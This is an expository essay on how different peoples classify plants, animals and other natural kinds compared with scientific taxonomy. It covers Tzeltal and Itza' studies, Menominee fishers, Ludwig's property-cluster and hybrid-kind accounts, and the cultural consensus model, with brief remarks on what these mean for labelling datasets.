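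Generic species, such as oak, seem to matter even to people who know little about them. American students mostly identify a tree or bird only as "tree" or "bird", while the Itza' give a more specific name. Yet *Folkbiology Doesn't Come from Folkpsychology* (Atran, Medin and colleagues, 2001) cites experiments in which both Americans and Itza' preferred the generic species when guessing which other living things share a property. Americans who could not have picked out an oak still expected oaks to have something in common. Familiarity can't explain the Americans' preference, so this is some of the better evidence for a universal rank.

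Hunn used a different measure, which gives 0 if every folk category exactly matches some scientific group and 1 if the two systems differ as much as possible. Tzeltal mammals scored 0.07, and his preliminary figure for birds was even lower. These scores aren't directly comparable with a correlation of 0.5, though they seem to show much closer agreement. Hunn's measure depends on whether each folk category has a scientific match, and most of these categories are basic kinds such as the turkey vulture. The correlation also depends on how people group those kinds.

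Mammals and birds are also easier to agree on than small invertebrates. Tzeltal speakers distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only eight kinds of butterflies and moths. The generic species with the most subdivisions (worms, butterflies and moths, flies, and spiders) are mixed collections of small animals. Large animals have few local relatives that look like them, so people almost inevitably agree on where one kind ends. People can divide small invertebrates in many more ways.

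### What a correlation of 0.75 leaves unexplained

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of distances that the other accounts for. That share is 56% for a correlation of 0.75, which leaves 44% unexplained, and 25% for a correlation of 0.5, which leaves 75%.

Atran and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to appearances and local concerns, though some of it will be noise. Both kinds of grouping are sensible for people who work in a forest. Going by appearances, the Itza' class bats with birds and treat swallows and swifts as one kind. Other groupings reflect local concerns. The Itza' group coral snakes with vipers, though biologists put them with cobras, and they treat two botanically distinct trees as varieties of one kind because the trees look similar and both have toxic sap.

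The wording of the task also matters. When researchers asked people to sort by similarity, everyone except undergraduates tended to reply "similar in what respects?" and then produced very different piles. The phrase "go together by nature" gave more consistent results, but steers people towards the kind of classification that biologists make. A woman in Siribinha asked which fish go together by nature might never mention which are *carregado*. High correlations therefore show that people have a classification close to the scientific one, but are weak evidence about any others they have.

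Occupation can matter as much as culture. Medin and colleagues cite a study of American tree experts whose correlations with scientific classification ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers sorted trees much as botanists do, while landscapers sorted them by how they wanted to use them. In another study, commercial fishermen agreed less with the scientific classification of sea fish than novices did. Expert birdwatchers, who aim to tell species apart, agreed with scientific classification more than novices did. A developer who hires experts to get closer to the scientific labels may therefore end up further from them, depending on the experts' occupation.

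Identical groupings can be based on different criteria. Ticks respond to almost exactly the animals that people call mammals, but they detect butyric acid rather than fur or milk. Two peoples could likewise sort animals into the same groups for different reasons, and they would then disagree about a new animal that met one people's criteria but not the other's.

Hunn concluded from his figures that nature constrains how people classify, since the Tzeltal and the biologists had arrived at similar results independently. He is probably right, but the two classifications are not completely independent because, as Atran and colleagues point out, European naturalists built scientific taxonomy on their own folk categories. In 1694 Joseph Tournefort grouped about 6,000 known species into some 600 genera, typically by placing foreign plants with a familiar European one. Modern biology has moved a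 long way from there, but some of the agreement may still come from ways of seeing and thinking that Tzeltal farmers and European botanists share, rather than from divisions in nature.

### Do people classify what is useful?

Berlin and Hunn changed their minds in opposite directions about whether folk classifications resemble scientific ones. In 1966 Berlin and his colleagues thought that folk classifications served particular needs and did not necessarily correspond to scientific ones. By 1974 he thought the two were fundamentally alike. Hunn defended that view in 1975 but attacked it in 1982, in an article on the "utilitarian factor". He argued that Berlin's formal hierarchy was the wrong model, and that ethnobiologists had neglected the practical reasons why people single out some living things and ignore others.

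The evidence from Tenejapa supports both views to some extent. Stings and honey plausibly explain why people there had 42 categories of ants, bees and wasps. But they also had 158 categories of birds, most of which had no known use, and although they lived by farming, they had 563 categories of animals against 720 of plants. They did not subdivide the turkey or the duck, which they had kept since before the Spanish conquest. Hays (1982), in *Utilitarian/Adaptationist Explanations of Folk Biological Classification*, cautioned that explaining a distinction by its usefulness requires examining what people do because of it and the value of doing so. Otherwise, one can find a use for almost any category after the fact.

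Part of the dispute is about which categories to count. Brown (1982) separates "general purpose" classes, which follow visible breaks in nature, from "special purpose" ones, which depend on factors such as habitat, poison, taboo or sacredness. If only general-purpose classes count as folk taxonomy, convergence with biology is much less surprising, because the definition has already removed most of the exceptions, including *carregado* fish. Randall and Hunn, in *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, also questioned whether "tree" and "bird", two supposedly general-purpose classes, follow the universal pattern that Brown had proposed for them.

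A classification can be hierarchical and also reflect usefulness. Posey and Plenderleith, who studied how the Kayapó of Brazil classify insects and other arthropods, agreed with Hunn that researchers had ignored practical matters but thought his attack on hierarchy needlessly polemical. *Does Cognition Still Matter in Ethnobiology?* (Ludwig 2018) describes how the two camps have since separated, as research on classification moved into cognitive science and ethnobiologists turned to conservation and livelihoods. It calls for a conversation that goes beyond universals versus relativity.

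### Menominee and European American fishers

The comparison of students with Itza' farmers could not separate culture from expertise, so Medin and colleagues looked for two groups who differed in culture but did nearly the same things. The Menominee reservation in Wisconsin borders Shawano County, where most people are of European descent. Fishers from both places fish rivers and lakes all year, use similar methods, and pursue mostly the same fish. The researchers recruited men whom others had named as experts. On average the Menominee had fished for 44 years and the European Americans for 37.5, and none had formal training in the science of fish. Both groups used the same common names for the species in the study, so species names would have worked as labels for either group.

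In the first experiment, 16 experts from each group sorted 44 species. The researchers analysed the results with the cultural consensus model, a statistical test of whether people's answers fit one shared answer key. The answers did fit one key, as the main pattern of agreement was 7.6 times as strong as the next and accounted for 57% of the variation. The Menominee also agreed among themselves in ways that the European Americans did not share.

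The reasons that people gave for their piles differed more than the piles:

| Reason for a group | European American | Menominee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological family or appearance | 62% | 33% |
| Human goals, such as "game fish" | 32% | 27% |
| Ecology, such as "river fish" | 6% | 40% |

European Americans tended to put trout near other prized fish, while the Menominee put them near other fish that live in rivers. Twelve European Americans and five Menominee had a category of undesirable or "garbage" fish, and only the European Americans put suckers in it. Four Menominee, most of whom had sorted by habitat, declined to merge or split their piles. This is a small but direct problem for the method, because a group of river fish includes fish from different biological families and may not fit sensibly into a tree.

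Both groups' trees correlated almost equally with the scientific one, at 0.62 for the European Americans and 0.60 for the Menominee. But the groups departed from the scientific tree in different ways, so these similar correlations don't mean that they classified fish the same way.

Next, the researchers asked 15 experts from each group how fish affect one another. They asked about every pair of 21 species in both directions, a total of 420 questions that took about an hour. The two groups again shared a model. Of the relations that at least 70% of either group reported, 85% were common to both, 14% came only from the Menominee and 1% only from the European Americans. Overall, the Menominee reported a relation in 62% of cases and the European Americans in 46%.

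The groups did not differ on simple food chains. The extra Menominee answers mostly concerned fish that help each other or affect each other in both directions. European Americans would say that northern pike eat walleye, for example, but not that a large walleye may eat a small pike. They seemed to be thinking of adult fish, the ones they try to catch. They also tended to say that predators affect baitfish that don't live in the same water, perhaps because they use one to catch the other. (On two-way relations the evidence is weaker. Once the researchers corrected for guessing, even the Menominee answers failed the test for consensus, though they agreed more than chance would predict.)

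The third experiment suggested that the Menominee did not know more than the European Americans. When 14 experts from each group sorted 40 species by shared habitat, and could put a fish in several piles, the difference between the groups disappeared. The consensus was stronger than before, accounting for 72% of the variation. The European Americans had known which fish live in rivers, but had rarely used this knowledge when asked which fish go together by nature.

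About a year after the questions on how fish affect one another, the researchers repeated 34 of the pairs with 14 experts from each group, allowing about 30 seconds per pair instead of six to ten. On these pairs, European Americans now reported an average of 29.3 relations, up from 17.3, including many more cases of fish eating another species' eggs. The Menominee average rose from 28.3 to 32.6, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically reliable.

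Medin and colleagues conclude that the two groups have much the same knowledge but different "habits of mind", which make some of it easier to recall. I give more weight to the habitat task than to the slower questions. The researchers had included the slower questions as filler in another interview and saw their value only later. They also changed both the number of questions and the pace, so either change could explain the result. Fourteen people per group may also be too few to detect a real difference.

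If they are right, the categories that a labelling project records depend partly on its working conditions. An annotator who gets a few seconds per item will supply whatever comes to mind first, so two groups could seem to hold different beliefs when more time or a more direct question would have shown that they agree. Similarly, the landscapers sorted trees by use, but when another task required them to reason about trees, they relied on biological groups like everyone else.

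Some differences will remain even with more time. In Guatemala, Itza' Maya and two immigrant groups who farm the same forest classify its plants and animals in similar ways, but only the Itza' say that plants and animals help each other. Medin and colleagues suspect that this is a real difference in belief, because people can interpret the same event differently. Someone watching a hummingbird at a banana plant might see it pollinating the plant or knocking the petals off.

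### Misjudging the neighbours

A follow-up, *Why Folkbiology Matters* (Medin, Ross and colleagues, 2006), examined values instead of knowledge. In it, 15 Menominee and 17 European American experts ranked 15 species by importance, ranked six goals of fishing, and rated 17 practices from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval).

The two groups ranked the species similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, although the Menominee placed more value on trout and the European Americans on muskie, a large sport fish. Neither group had a consensus about goals, but the Menominee put more weight on food. Both disapproved of selling fish and of keeping undersized ones. On spearing walleye or northern pike, the European Americans averaged 1.0 and the Menominee 4.0, the neutral point of the scale, but hardly any Menominee were neutral. They split about equally between strong approval and strong disapproval.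 Opponents argued that spearing kills females and wastes their eggs, and supporters replied that they spear only males.

The researchers then asked 14 experts from each group to predict how equally expert fishers in the other community would answer. Both groups predicted the species rankings very accurately, with correlations of 0.93 or more. Their predictions about practices were much worse:

| Practice | Group rated | Its own average | The neighbours' prediction |
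| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling fish | Menominee | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Keeping undersized fish | Menominee | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Fishing on spawning beds | Menominee | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Mounting a trophy fish | European American | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Fishing contests | European American | 4.9 | 6.7 |

The Menominee exaggerated their European American neighbours' enthusiasm for trophies and contests. The European Americans went further and expected the Menominee to approve of practices that both groups reject. People can describe themselves too favourably, but surveys had found healthy and abundant fish on the reservation, which would be surprising if its fishers behaved as their neighbours imagined. Medin and colleagues suggest that differences in goals contributed to these misjudgements, as did news coverage of disputes over spearfishing. When shown the real ratings, European Americans commonly replied that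 they had probably been thinking of the Chippewa, another people in Wisconsin, whose spearfishing had been on television.

These experts had fished beside the Menominee for decades and could say almost exactly which fish they valued, but they would still have been poor annotators of Menominee values. Those who did predict the ratings well tended to be men who had first-hand experience with Menominee fishers.

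## Why do some categories have no counterpart in another taxonomy?

The two groups of fishers in Wisconsin misjudged each other's values, but they meant the same fish by "northern pike". Tzeltal speakers in Chiapas, by contrast, have a class of mushrooms, *tsa' wakax*, with no counterpart in a mycologist's taxonomy. In *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge* (2016), the philosopher David Ludwig tries to explain with one idea why so many categories match across peoples and why others don't.

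### Kinds as clusters of properties

A property cluster is a set of features that tend to occur together, so that some of them allow a guess at the rest. Jaguars share a fur pattern, a bone structure, a way of hunting and a place in the food chain. No single feature is essential. A jaguar born without a tail is still a jaguar, and Ludwig and El-Hani (2025) add in *Transformative Transdisciplinarity* that no particular gene is essential either. But the features occur together reliably enough that a zoologist can infer from a skeleton that an animal was a jaguar, from its being a jaguar how it probably behaved, or from its teeth alone how it hunted. "Animal born on a Tuesday" is also a category, with a sharper boundary than "jaguar", but knowing that an animal was born on a Tuesday tells you nothing else about it.

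Because the features occur together, people can use different features to identify the same cluster. A Tzeltal hunter might recognise *balam* by the smell of its droppings, and a zoologist *Panthera onca* by its DNA. Both names refer to the same animals, so the hunter and the zoologist can pool what they know.

Pooling knowledge can also lead to hypotheses that neither side had. Fishers in Siribinha, the Brazilian village with the *carregado* fish, use the call of the *gacici* hawk as a sign that the tide has turned and that they will soon need to collect their catch. Biologists have published almost nothing about this hawk, but they know that some birds of prey form lasting pairs and hunt together. Combining the two, Ludwig and El-Hani propose in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology* (2020), as a hypothesis worth testing, that the hawk is telling its mate that crabs are available.

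### Counting whales under the ice

Ludwig's best-known example concerns bowhead whales in Alaska, with figures from a 2000 article by Henry Huntington. Indigenous whalers fought a general hunting ban in 1977 and won a quota instead. To set the quota, scientists counted the whales by sight and estimated fewer than 3,000. The hunters objected that when the channels of open water close, bowheads keep migrating under the ice, where the observers could not see them. A new census that took this into account put the population at 6,000 to 8,000.

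The two sides disagreed by a factor of at least two, but they agreed on what a bowhead is. The hunters knew a property of the shared kind that the scientists didn't, so the scientists could put it straight into their count. (Ludwig does not say how much of the increase came from this correction and how much from other changes in method or from growth in the population.)

In another of Ludwig's examples, Inuit in Nunavut told biologists that eider ducks spend the winter in pockets of open water surrounded by ice. The resulting survey found that the population had fallen by 75%, a decline that biologists would otherwise have missed. Inuit hunt eiders, so the example counts against the suspicion that hunters favour high estimates.

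People can share a category and still not accept each other's knowledge. Ludwig and El-Hani describe a dispute between Canadian government biologists and commercial clam diggers of the Kwakwaka'wakw First Nation. Both sides were talking about the same clams but disagreed about what counts as good evidence, so more careful translation would not have helped. The biologists dug randomly chosen plots with straight edges. They could repeat this procedure anywhere such a plot fit, which ruled out some places where clams were plentiful, such as along rock walls. The diggers judged by what they harvested, which also depended on who was digging.

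### Why the clusters differ

Ludwig gives two reasons why people won't all eventually arrive at the same list of categories, even if nature contains clusters and people notice them.

One reason is that people classify things for different purposes, so different properties matter to them. Yucatec Maya farmers classify soils by features that affect what they can grow, such as depth, stoniness and drainage. The World Reference Base for Soil Resources, an international classification, often leaves these features out. Both classifications describe real properties of the same ground, so no soil test could show that one is right and the other wrong.

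Ludwig and Weiskopf treat this dependence on goals as a matter of degree. They call a category "anthropic" to the extent that it depends on particular human purposes, and a "bottleneck" to the extent that people with very different purposes all arrive at it. The jaguar is a bottleneck because it differs from every other American cat in looks, behaviour and ancestry, so people who attend to any of these will separate it from the others. Soils tend to grade into one another, so where people divide them depends much more on their purposes.

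Purposes also affect which senses people rely on. Ludwig and Weiskopf report that the Semelai and Semaq Beri of Malaysia classify game animals and other foods by smell, and that many of their ritual prohibitions depend on these classes. Even a collection of photographs that included every one of these animals would not record the smells used to classify them.

The other reason is that some clusters exist only in certain places. In the highlands of Chiapas, *tsa' wakax* are usually small, brownish, short-lived mushrooms with gills and thin stalks. They grow in grassland between June and October, shrivel in the sun and are inedible. Someone there who finds a thin-stalked mushroom in a field in October can guess that it isn't food. Ludwig doubts that the same guess would be safe in the Appalachian Mountains, where similar-looking mushrooms might grow in other habitats and seasons. Two peoples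 with the same goals could thus need different categories because they live in different places.

This part of the argument is plausible but untested, since Ludwig does not compare Appalachian mushrooms with those of Chiapas. English-speaking mushroom hunters also have an informal class, "little brown mushrooms", for the many small, drab species that are hard to tell apart and not worth the risk of eating. So the category may be less local than he suggests, though the guesses it supports could still fail on another continent.

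### Kinds that are partly social

Some clusters mix biological properties with social ones, and Ludwig calls these hybrid kinds. Suppose a community uses two varieties of a mushroom as different medicines. A mycologist may see that they differ slightly in colour and chemistry but regard this as minor variation within one species. In the community, the varieties also differ in price, medical use and spiritual meaning, and they are two kinds when those properties are included.

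That example is hypothetical, but Ludwig, Banuoku and colleagues describe a real one in *Southern Ontologies*, from Koro, a Dagara village in north-western Ghana. People there distinguish "seeds for life" (sorghum, millet, Bambara beans, cowpeas and yams) from "seeds for commerce" (maize, rice, sweet potatoes and groundnuts). Botany doesn't separate the two groups, since sorghum and maize are both grasses, and cowpeas and groundnuts are both legumes. Yet people can infer a good deal about a crop from its group. Nobody may eat a seed for life until the land priests have performed the rituals for it, and a bereaved family has to display a bundle of sorghum at the funeral or face ridicule. The seeds for commerce arrived more recently and have no place in these rituals. Because the rituals require the older crops, farmers keep planting them, which leaves the village something to eat when the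 cash crops fail.

### Three ways for two lists to meet

Ludwig distinguishes three cases, which differ in who knows the properties and who recognises the kind:

- Both sides recognise the kind, and each knows some properties that the other doesn't. Bowheads and jaguars are examples.
- Only one side recognises the kind, and only that side knows the properties that its members share. To the other side, the members look like an arbitrary handful of things.
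- Both sides know some of the properties, but only one side recognises the kind, because only that side knows or cares about the rest of the cluster. The two medicinal mushrooms are an example.

He suspects that it is more common for one side to know part of a cluster than to miss it completely.

The cases also require different repairs to a dataset. If the kind is shared, a developer can keep the label and add a field for the missing property. If the developer's side already knows some of the properties, the existing records may contain enough clues for local people to sort them again. But if it has missed the whole cluster, the records may not include the relevant properties. A close-up of a brown cap does not show that the mushroom was growing in a field in August, so relabelling the picture cannot recover that information.

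### Between full translation and separate worlds

Ludwig and El-Hani generalized these cases into a framework of partial overlap. They represent two groups' assumptions as sets, *K₁* and *K₂*. The intersection, *K₁ ∩ K₂*, contains the assumptions the groups share, while *K₁ ∖ K₂* and *K₂ ∖ K₁* contain those that only one group holds. They apply this framework to ontologies, values, and methods of finding things out.

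*Tsa' wakax* and the Dagara seeds count against one of the two extreme views that the framework is meant to replace. On this view, which Ludwig and El-Hani associate with Brent Berlin, different peoples recognise the same kinds because nature is divided that way, so a good enough translator should always find the counterpart.

The opposite view is that different peoples live in different worlds and their categories have no common measure. The anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro has written that "comparing the commensurable is a task for accountants, not anthropologists". Ludwig and El-Hani reply, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, that we can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. Before two people can disagree about how to classify a mushroom, they have to agree about a great deal, including which mushroom they are looking at. If they agreed on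 nothing, neither could tell that the other classified it differently.

Ludwig and El-Hani also object on practical grounds, because people need shared categories to complain. Fishers in Siribinha say that Brazilian law protects *robalo branco*, a kind of snook, at the wrong time of year. Officials can act on this only if they know that *robalo branco* is the fish the law calls *Centropomus parallelus*.

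Even here, the match isn't exact. Elsewhere in their 2025 book, Ludwig and El-Hani report that *Centropomus parallelus* covers two kinds that the fishers keep apart, *robalo branco* and *robalo espalmado*. If the two need protection in different months, a law written for the species will be wrong about at least one of them. (In yet another passage they put *robalo espalmado* under a different species, so the matching is evidently difficult even for people who have worked in the village for years.)

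The diagram of two sets oversimplifies these examples because it counts a category as either shared or not. The same fishers divide sandpipers into small and large, while ornithologists recognise at least six species among the small ones and five among the large. Neither local category is identical to any species, so both lie outside the diagram's intersection, yet anyone with a bird guide could convert the species names into the local ones without error.

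### Nadasdy's objection

The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy argued in 1999 that projects to integrate traditional knowledge with science treat it as a new form of data for existing bureaucracies. Scientists and resource managers then decide what to do with it and keep what suits them. As Ludwig and El-Hani quote him, whole aspects of Aboriginal people's reality "fall outside the established categories of scientific resource management" and so are left out. Hunters also have to show that their knowledge meets scientific standards, while nobody asks scientists to meet the hunters' standards.

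The bowhead census succeeded, but it still fits Nadasdy's description rather well. The managers wanted to count the whales, and they accepted a fact about migration that helped them do so. If the hunters had said that whales give themselves to crews who treat them with respect, there would have been no place for it in the census. Still, the hunters wanted a fair quota, and the migration fact helped them get one. Nadasdy objects to selection, but selected knowledge can be both true and useful to the people who supplied it. These works also do not measure how often managers discard something that mattered.

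Ignoring local knowledge altogether can be worse. During the Green Revolution, the campaign to raise harvests with new crop varieties and chemicals, planners in Bali suppressed a traditional network of temples that managed water for the rice fields. Water shortages and pest outbreaks followed. One American engineer complained to the anthropologist Stephen Lansing that the Balinese needed a hydrologist, not a high priest. In Ludwig's terms, a water temple is a good candidate for a hybrid kind because it has both religious and hydrological properties, and the engineer recognised only the religious ones.

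### Can a useful category be a mistake?

Defending local categories because they serve local purposes may seem to excuse plain error. Farmers in Coração de Maria, a district of Bahia, class mealybugs as fungi, whereas biologists class them as insects. The farmers do so because adult females stay in one place, have no obvious head or thorax, and damage manioc plants much as a fungus would. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the farmers' classification reflects a different sort of expertise, but a sceptic will answer that mealybugs are insects regardless of anyone's expertise.

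A category is different from the claims people make about its members. "Small, motionless things that spoil manioc" is a good category, though it is neither true nor false. "A fungicide will kill this" is a claim, and it could lead a farmer with mealybugs to waste money on the wrong chemical. Ludwig and colleagues concede that farmers who use pesticides would need to tell mealybugs from fungi. The same category can therefore be useful for one job and bad for another, but the truth of the fungicide claim doesn't depend on who makes it or why.

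The farmers are right to say "it's a fungus" if they use the word for anything that spreads over a plant like mould and makes it sick, but wrong if they mean whatever biologists mean by it. A researcher could find out by showing a farmer the insect's legs through a magnifying glass and asking whether it is still a fungus, but Ludwig and colleagues do not report doing so. In other cases, the translator may have introduced the error. The Itza' Maya place bats with birds in a group called *ch'iich'*. Many of its members have wings and light bones and help spread seeds, and the grouping only looks like a mistake if someone translates *ch'iich'* as "bird".

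The distinction also matters for the *carregado* fish. On Búzios the category roughly tracks what the fish eat, but the claim that they inflame wounds is a medical one and needs its own evidence. A database can record that islanders call a fish *carregado* without asserting anything about wounds. Scientists can also make mistakes about a valid category, as they did when they counted fewer than 3,000 bowheads.

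Under Ludwig's original account, a category can fail, because one can check whether its members share a cluster of properties. Ludwig and El-Hani have since loosened this requirement, accepting that some good categories aren't clusters. Edible mushrooms, for instance, may have little in common except that people can eat them. Ludwig and El-Hani think such cases fit better under a proposal by the philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon, who require only that a category be grounded in some aspect of the world and achieve the aim people have for it. This standard is more realistic but also easier to meet, because a determined defender can usually think of an aim. It needs the same caution that Hays urged about explaining folk categories by their usefulness.

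### Spirits, relatives and sacred places

Property clusters work well for fish and soil, but it is hard to say which properties would make up the cluster for a spirit. Ludwig admitted in 2016 that his account applies to such cases only in a limited way. He recommended starting with small differences that outsiders can understand and leaving the most startling ones for later.

Some startling cases become less startling on inspection. According to the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn, the Runa of the Ecuadorian Amazon hold that forests think. Plants exchange information and respond to their surroundings, and scientists disagree about whether to call this cognition. An outsider can therefore partly understand the Runa's claim by using "think" more broadly, although this may not be the sense the Runa intend.

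Other cases cannot be treated this way. Women in north-eastern Brazil who make their living from the babassu palm call the tree their mother. Adriana Ressiore, who spent eight weeks with their movement, reports in Ludwig and El-Hani's book that they meant this as more than a metaphor. In Jaltepec, a village in southern Mexico, Matthias Kramm joined Ayuuk people who climbed a sacred hill to sacrifice chickens and give thanks for what they had received that year. Even a long list of the properties of the palm and the hill could miss the main point, that people owe them something.

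Ludwig and El-Hani now say it is often better to ask what a category does than what it represents. Calling a palm "mother" commits people to caring for it. When New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, officials could accept duties towards the river without agreeing on what makes a river a person.

This avoids reducing spirits to property clusters, but it risks reducing them to their social effects. Caipora, a forest being in Brazilian tradition, leads hunters to game and punishes those who take too much, mistreat animals or hunt on forbidden days. In Boipeba, another fishing community in Bahia, residents said that Caipora made fishermen lose their way if they stripped too much bark from the red mangroves. A conservation scientist would support the same limit on bark, and would agree with the residents if a survey asked whether taking too much is wrong. But the scientist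 would see no harm in hunting on a forbidden day if game was plentiful, so the scientist's values and the residents' only partly overlap.

In their 2025 book, Ludwig and El-Hani themselves call it a little too convenient to see Caipora as a guardian of sustainable fishing. An elderly fisherman in Siribinha told their colleague Julia Turska that Caipora had once blinded him in the city of Salvador, so that he no longer recognised a street he knew. His claim was about what had happened to him, not about mangroves, and an account of Caipora's role in conservation leaves it out. Yet he also said that Caipora is like "a dream that passes by us", so it is hard to say exactly what he was claiming.

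### The right to keep one's own categories

Ludwig draws a political conclusion from this, which he calls "ontological self-determination", a term he borrows from Viveiros de Castro. He argues, roughly, that communities are entitled to pursue their own goals in their own surroundings. They need categories that suit both, and these will sometimes differ from scientific ones, so the entitlement has to include the use of their own categories. A conservation project, for example, should not require Indigenous partners to restate what they know in scientific terms.

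The philosopher Kyle Whyte, whom Ludwig cites, makes a related distinction between two values of Indigenous knowledge. It has supplemental value when it gives scientists data they lack, as with the bowheads, and governance value when it helps Indigenous peoples plan their own future. A project that looks only for supplemental value will tend to overlook categories that matter for governance.

The argument is convincing as long as both sides can keep their own lists, as when Maya farmers use their soil classes and soil scientists use theirs. It is less decisive when everyone has to share one list, as with a fishing law or the label space of a shared model. People usually explain self-determination as the idea that those affected should decide. Ludwig and El-Hani point out that a decision about a forest affects the people who live in it, the people who live near it and, through the climate,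 everybody else. They leave open which of these groups should decide, and the legal claims to authority are a separate matter.

Ludwig and El-Hani have also changed what the right to keep a category depends on. In 2016, Ludwig wrote that a community's ontological commitments are justified only if they have the virtues that matter in their own domain, such as helping people to farm or hunt. That would leave the sacred hill's status uncertain. The 2025 book says that communities do not have to explain what their categories represent before others respect their right to keep them. This protects the hill and Caipora, but the protection now rests on self-government instead of property clusters, much as freedom of religion doesn't depend on which religion is true. The right to keep a category is therefore not evidence for any claim about its members. An adviser in Coração de Maria could respect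 the farmers' use of "fungus" and still owe them a warning that fungicide is the wrong treatment for mealybugs.

Both versions give the right to a community, but its members may not share one set of categories. The fisherman who got lost in Salvador shares a house with his daughter-in-law. She told Turska that Caipora belonged to the older days, compared the stories to Psalm 91, and thought that such figures might exist to defend nature.

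## How can one tell whether a community shares one set of categories?

If people in one household in Siribinha can disagree about Caipora, the village as a whole may disagree about much else. To find out how widely a community shares its categories, researchers ask many people the same questions separately and measure how closely the answers match. Differences are hard to interpret because people may sort fish differently, or some may only know less about fish, and outsiders have no answer key to check the answers against.

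### Free lists and triads

The simplest procedure is a free list. Renck and colleagues asked 91 people in Siribinha, about a fifth of the village, "What fish do you know?" and wrote down the names in the order given. They named 197 kinds in all. To find the fish that matter most to the village as a whole, the researchers scored each fish by its place in each list. In a list of ten, the first fish scores 10/10, the second 9/10 and the last 1/10, while a fish missing from the list scores 0. A fish's salience is its average score over all the lists. *Tainha*, a mullet, appeared in 85 of the 91 lists and had a salience of 0.72. Thirty-three kinds stood out as salient, while 73 came up only once.

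A free list shows what comes to mind, which depends partly on what people do all day, so someone who leaves out a tree may well know it. In *Ethnography and Experiments*, Ross and Medin report asking 130 Tzotzil Maya in Zinacantán, in the highlands of Chiapas, to name trees. Women named 9.7 on average and men 8.5. The researchers had predicted that women would name more, because many men had given up farming for work such as driving, while women still gathered firewood. Women were more likely to name the black oak, for instance, and 79 of the 90 people who named it gave firewood as its main use.

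Free lists also don't show how people group the things they name. To find out, researchers can use triads, showing someone three items and asking which is the most different. They count the other two as similar. Berlin and colleagues did this with one man and the names of five vines. Ten fish make 120 possible triads, so researchers use a selection in which every pair of fish appears equally often. Thirty triads are enough to show each of the 45 pairs twice, since each triad contains three pairs.

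A triad lets people choose which features to go by, but it doesn't record their reasons. One person in Siribinha set *xaréu* and *bagre* apart from the other fish because they are less tasty, another because they have no scales, and a third because both are *carregado*. Given those two and a snook, all three people would probably pick the snook as the odd one out.

### The cultural consensus model

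*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) gives a way to score people's answers without an answer key. If a community has one accepted answer to a question, people who know it will agree with one another, while people who guess will agree only by chance. One can therefore estimate how much each person knows from the pattern of agreement alone.

The cultural consensus model assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to any question. The probability that person *i* knows an answer is *D_i*, which Romney and colleagues call competence. Someone who doesn't know the answer picks at random from the *L* options.

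Two people will give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses right, or if both guess and happen to pick the same option. Adding up these cases gives the share of questions on which they should match:

*M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L*

Rearranging gives

*D_i × D_j = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1)*

The right-hand side is their agreement corrected for guessing. Two people who guess on every yes-or-no question will agree on about half of them, and the correction sets that level of agreement to zero.

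Suppose that Ana, Bento and Clara say which of a long list of fish are *carregado*. (The people and numbers are invented.) Ana and Bento match on 74% of the fish, Ana and Clara on 70%, and Bento and Clara on 65%. With *L* = 2, the corrected agreements are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. These are the products of the three competences taken in pairs:

- Ana × Bento = 0.48
- Ana × Clara = 0.40
- Bento × Clara = 0.30

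Multiplying 0.48 by 0.40 and dividing by 0.30 gives 0.64, the square of Ana's competence, so her competence is 0.8. Bento's is 0.6 and Clara's is 0.5. The researcher doesn't yet know which fish are *carregado*, but now knows whose answers to trust most. The model then calculates the most likely answer to each question, giving more weight to the more competent people. If someone with a competence of 0.8 says yes and someone with 0.2 says no, the chance that "yes" is the accepted answer is about 86%.

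Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who took a true-or-false quiz of 40 general-knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The key they reconstructed was right on 39 of the 40 questions. It was wrong about whether an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*, because most of the students thought he did. The star was Kirk Douglas. The model recovers what people believe, so a researcher can use it to learn what belongs to a local category like *carregado*, but not what actually inflames a wound.

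The method also needs few people. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. This would appeal to developers with small budgets, but the calculation assumes that everyone shares one answer key.

### Testing for a single key

Three people are too few to test that assumption well, because three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution. Ten people form 45 pairs, and ten competence scores will not reproduce all 45 levels of agreement unless the people share something like a common answer key.

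To check, researchers put all the agreements in a table and run a factor analysis, which separates the table into patterns and measures the size of each, called its eigenvalue. If the community shares one answer key, there should be one large pattern and several small ones. Romney and colleagues wanted the largest to account for "several times" as much of the variation as the next, and many researchers have since used a ratio of at least 3 to 1 as a rule of thumb. Each person's loading, which measures how strongly their answers follow the main pattern, should also be positive.

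The signs of the loadings matter as well as the ratio of eigenvalues. If half the people in a village gave the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and the other half gave the opposite answer to every question, a single pattern would describe them all perfectly, with loadings of +1 for one half and −1 for the other. The ratio of eigenvalues would be enormous, and only the minus signs would show that the village was divided.

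Romney and colleagues reanalysed interviews from a Guatemalan town in which 24 people had divided 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The main pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in answers and the next for 8%. All 24 people called measles, smallpox and whooping cough contagious. But when 23 people divided the same diseases by whether they need hot or cold remedies, the two largest patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative loadings. The researchers analysed the other 12 separately to check whether the town contained two groups, each with its own shared set of answers, but found no single set among those 12 either. Asking whether a community has a consensus is therefore too vague, because the answer can differ from one subject to the next.

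The test can't distinguish disagreement about categories from disagreement about how to apply them. These people could all mean the same thing by a cold remedy and still disagree about which diseases call for one.

The 3-to-1 threshold is only a convention, and a ratio of 2.9 is not very different from one of 3.1. In *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) proposed assessing the model's fit with proportional reduction in error, a general statistical measure of how much better one can predict something with a model than without it.

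### The fish of Siribinha

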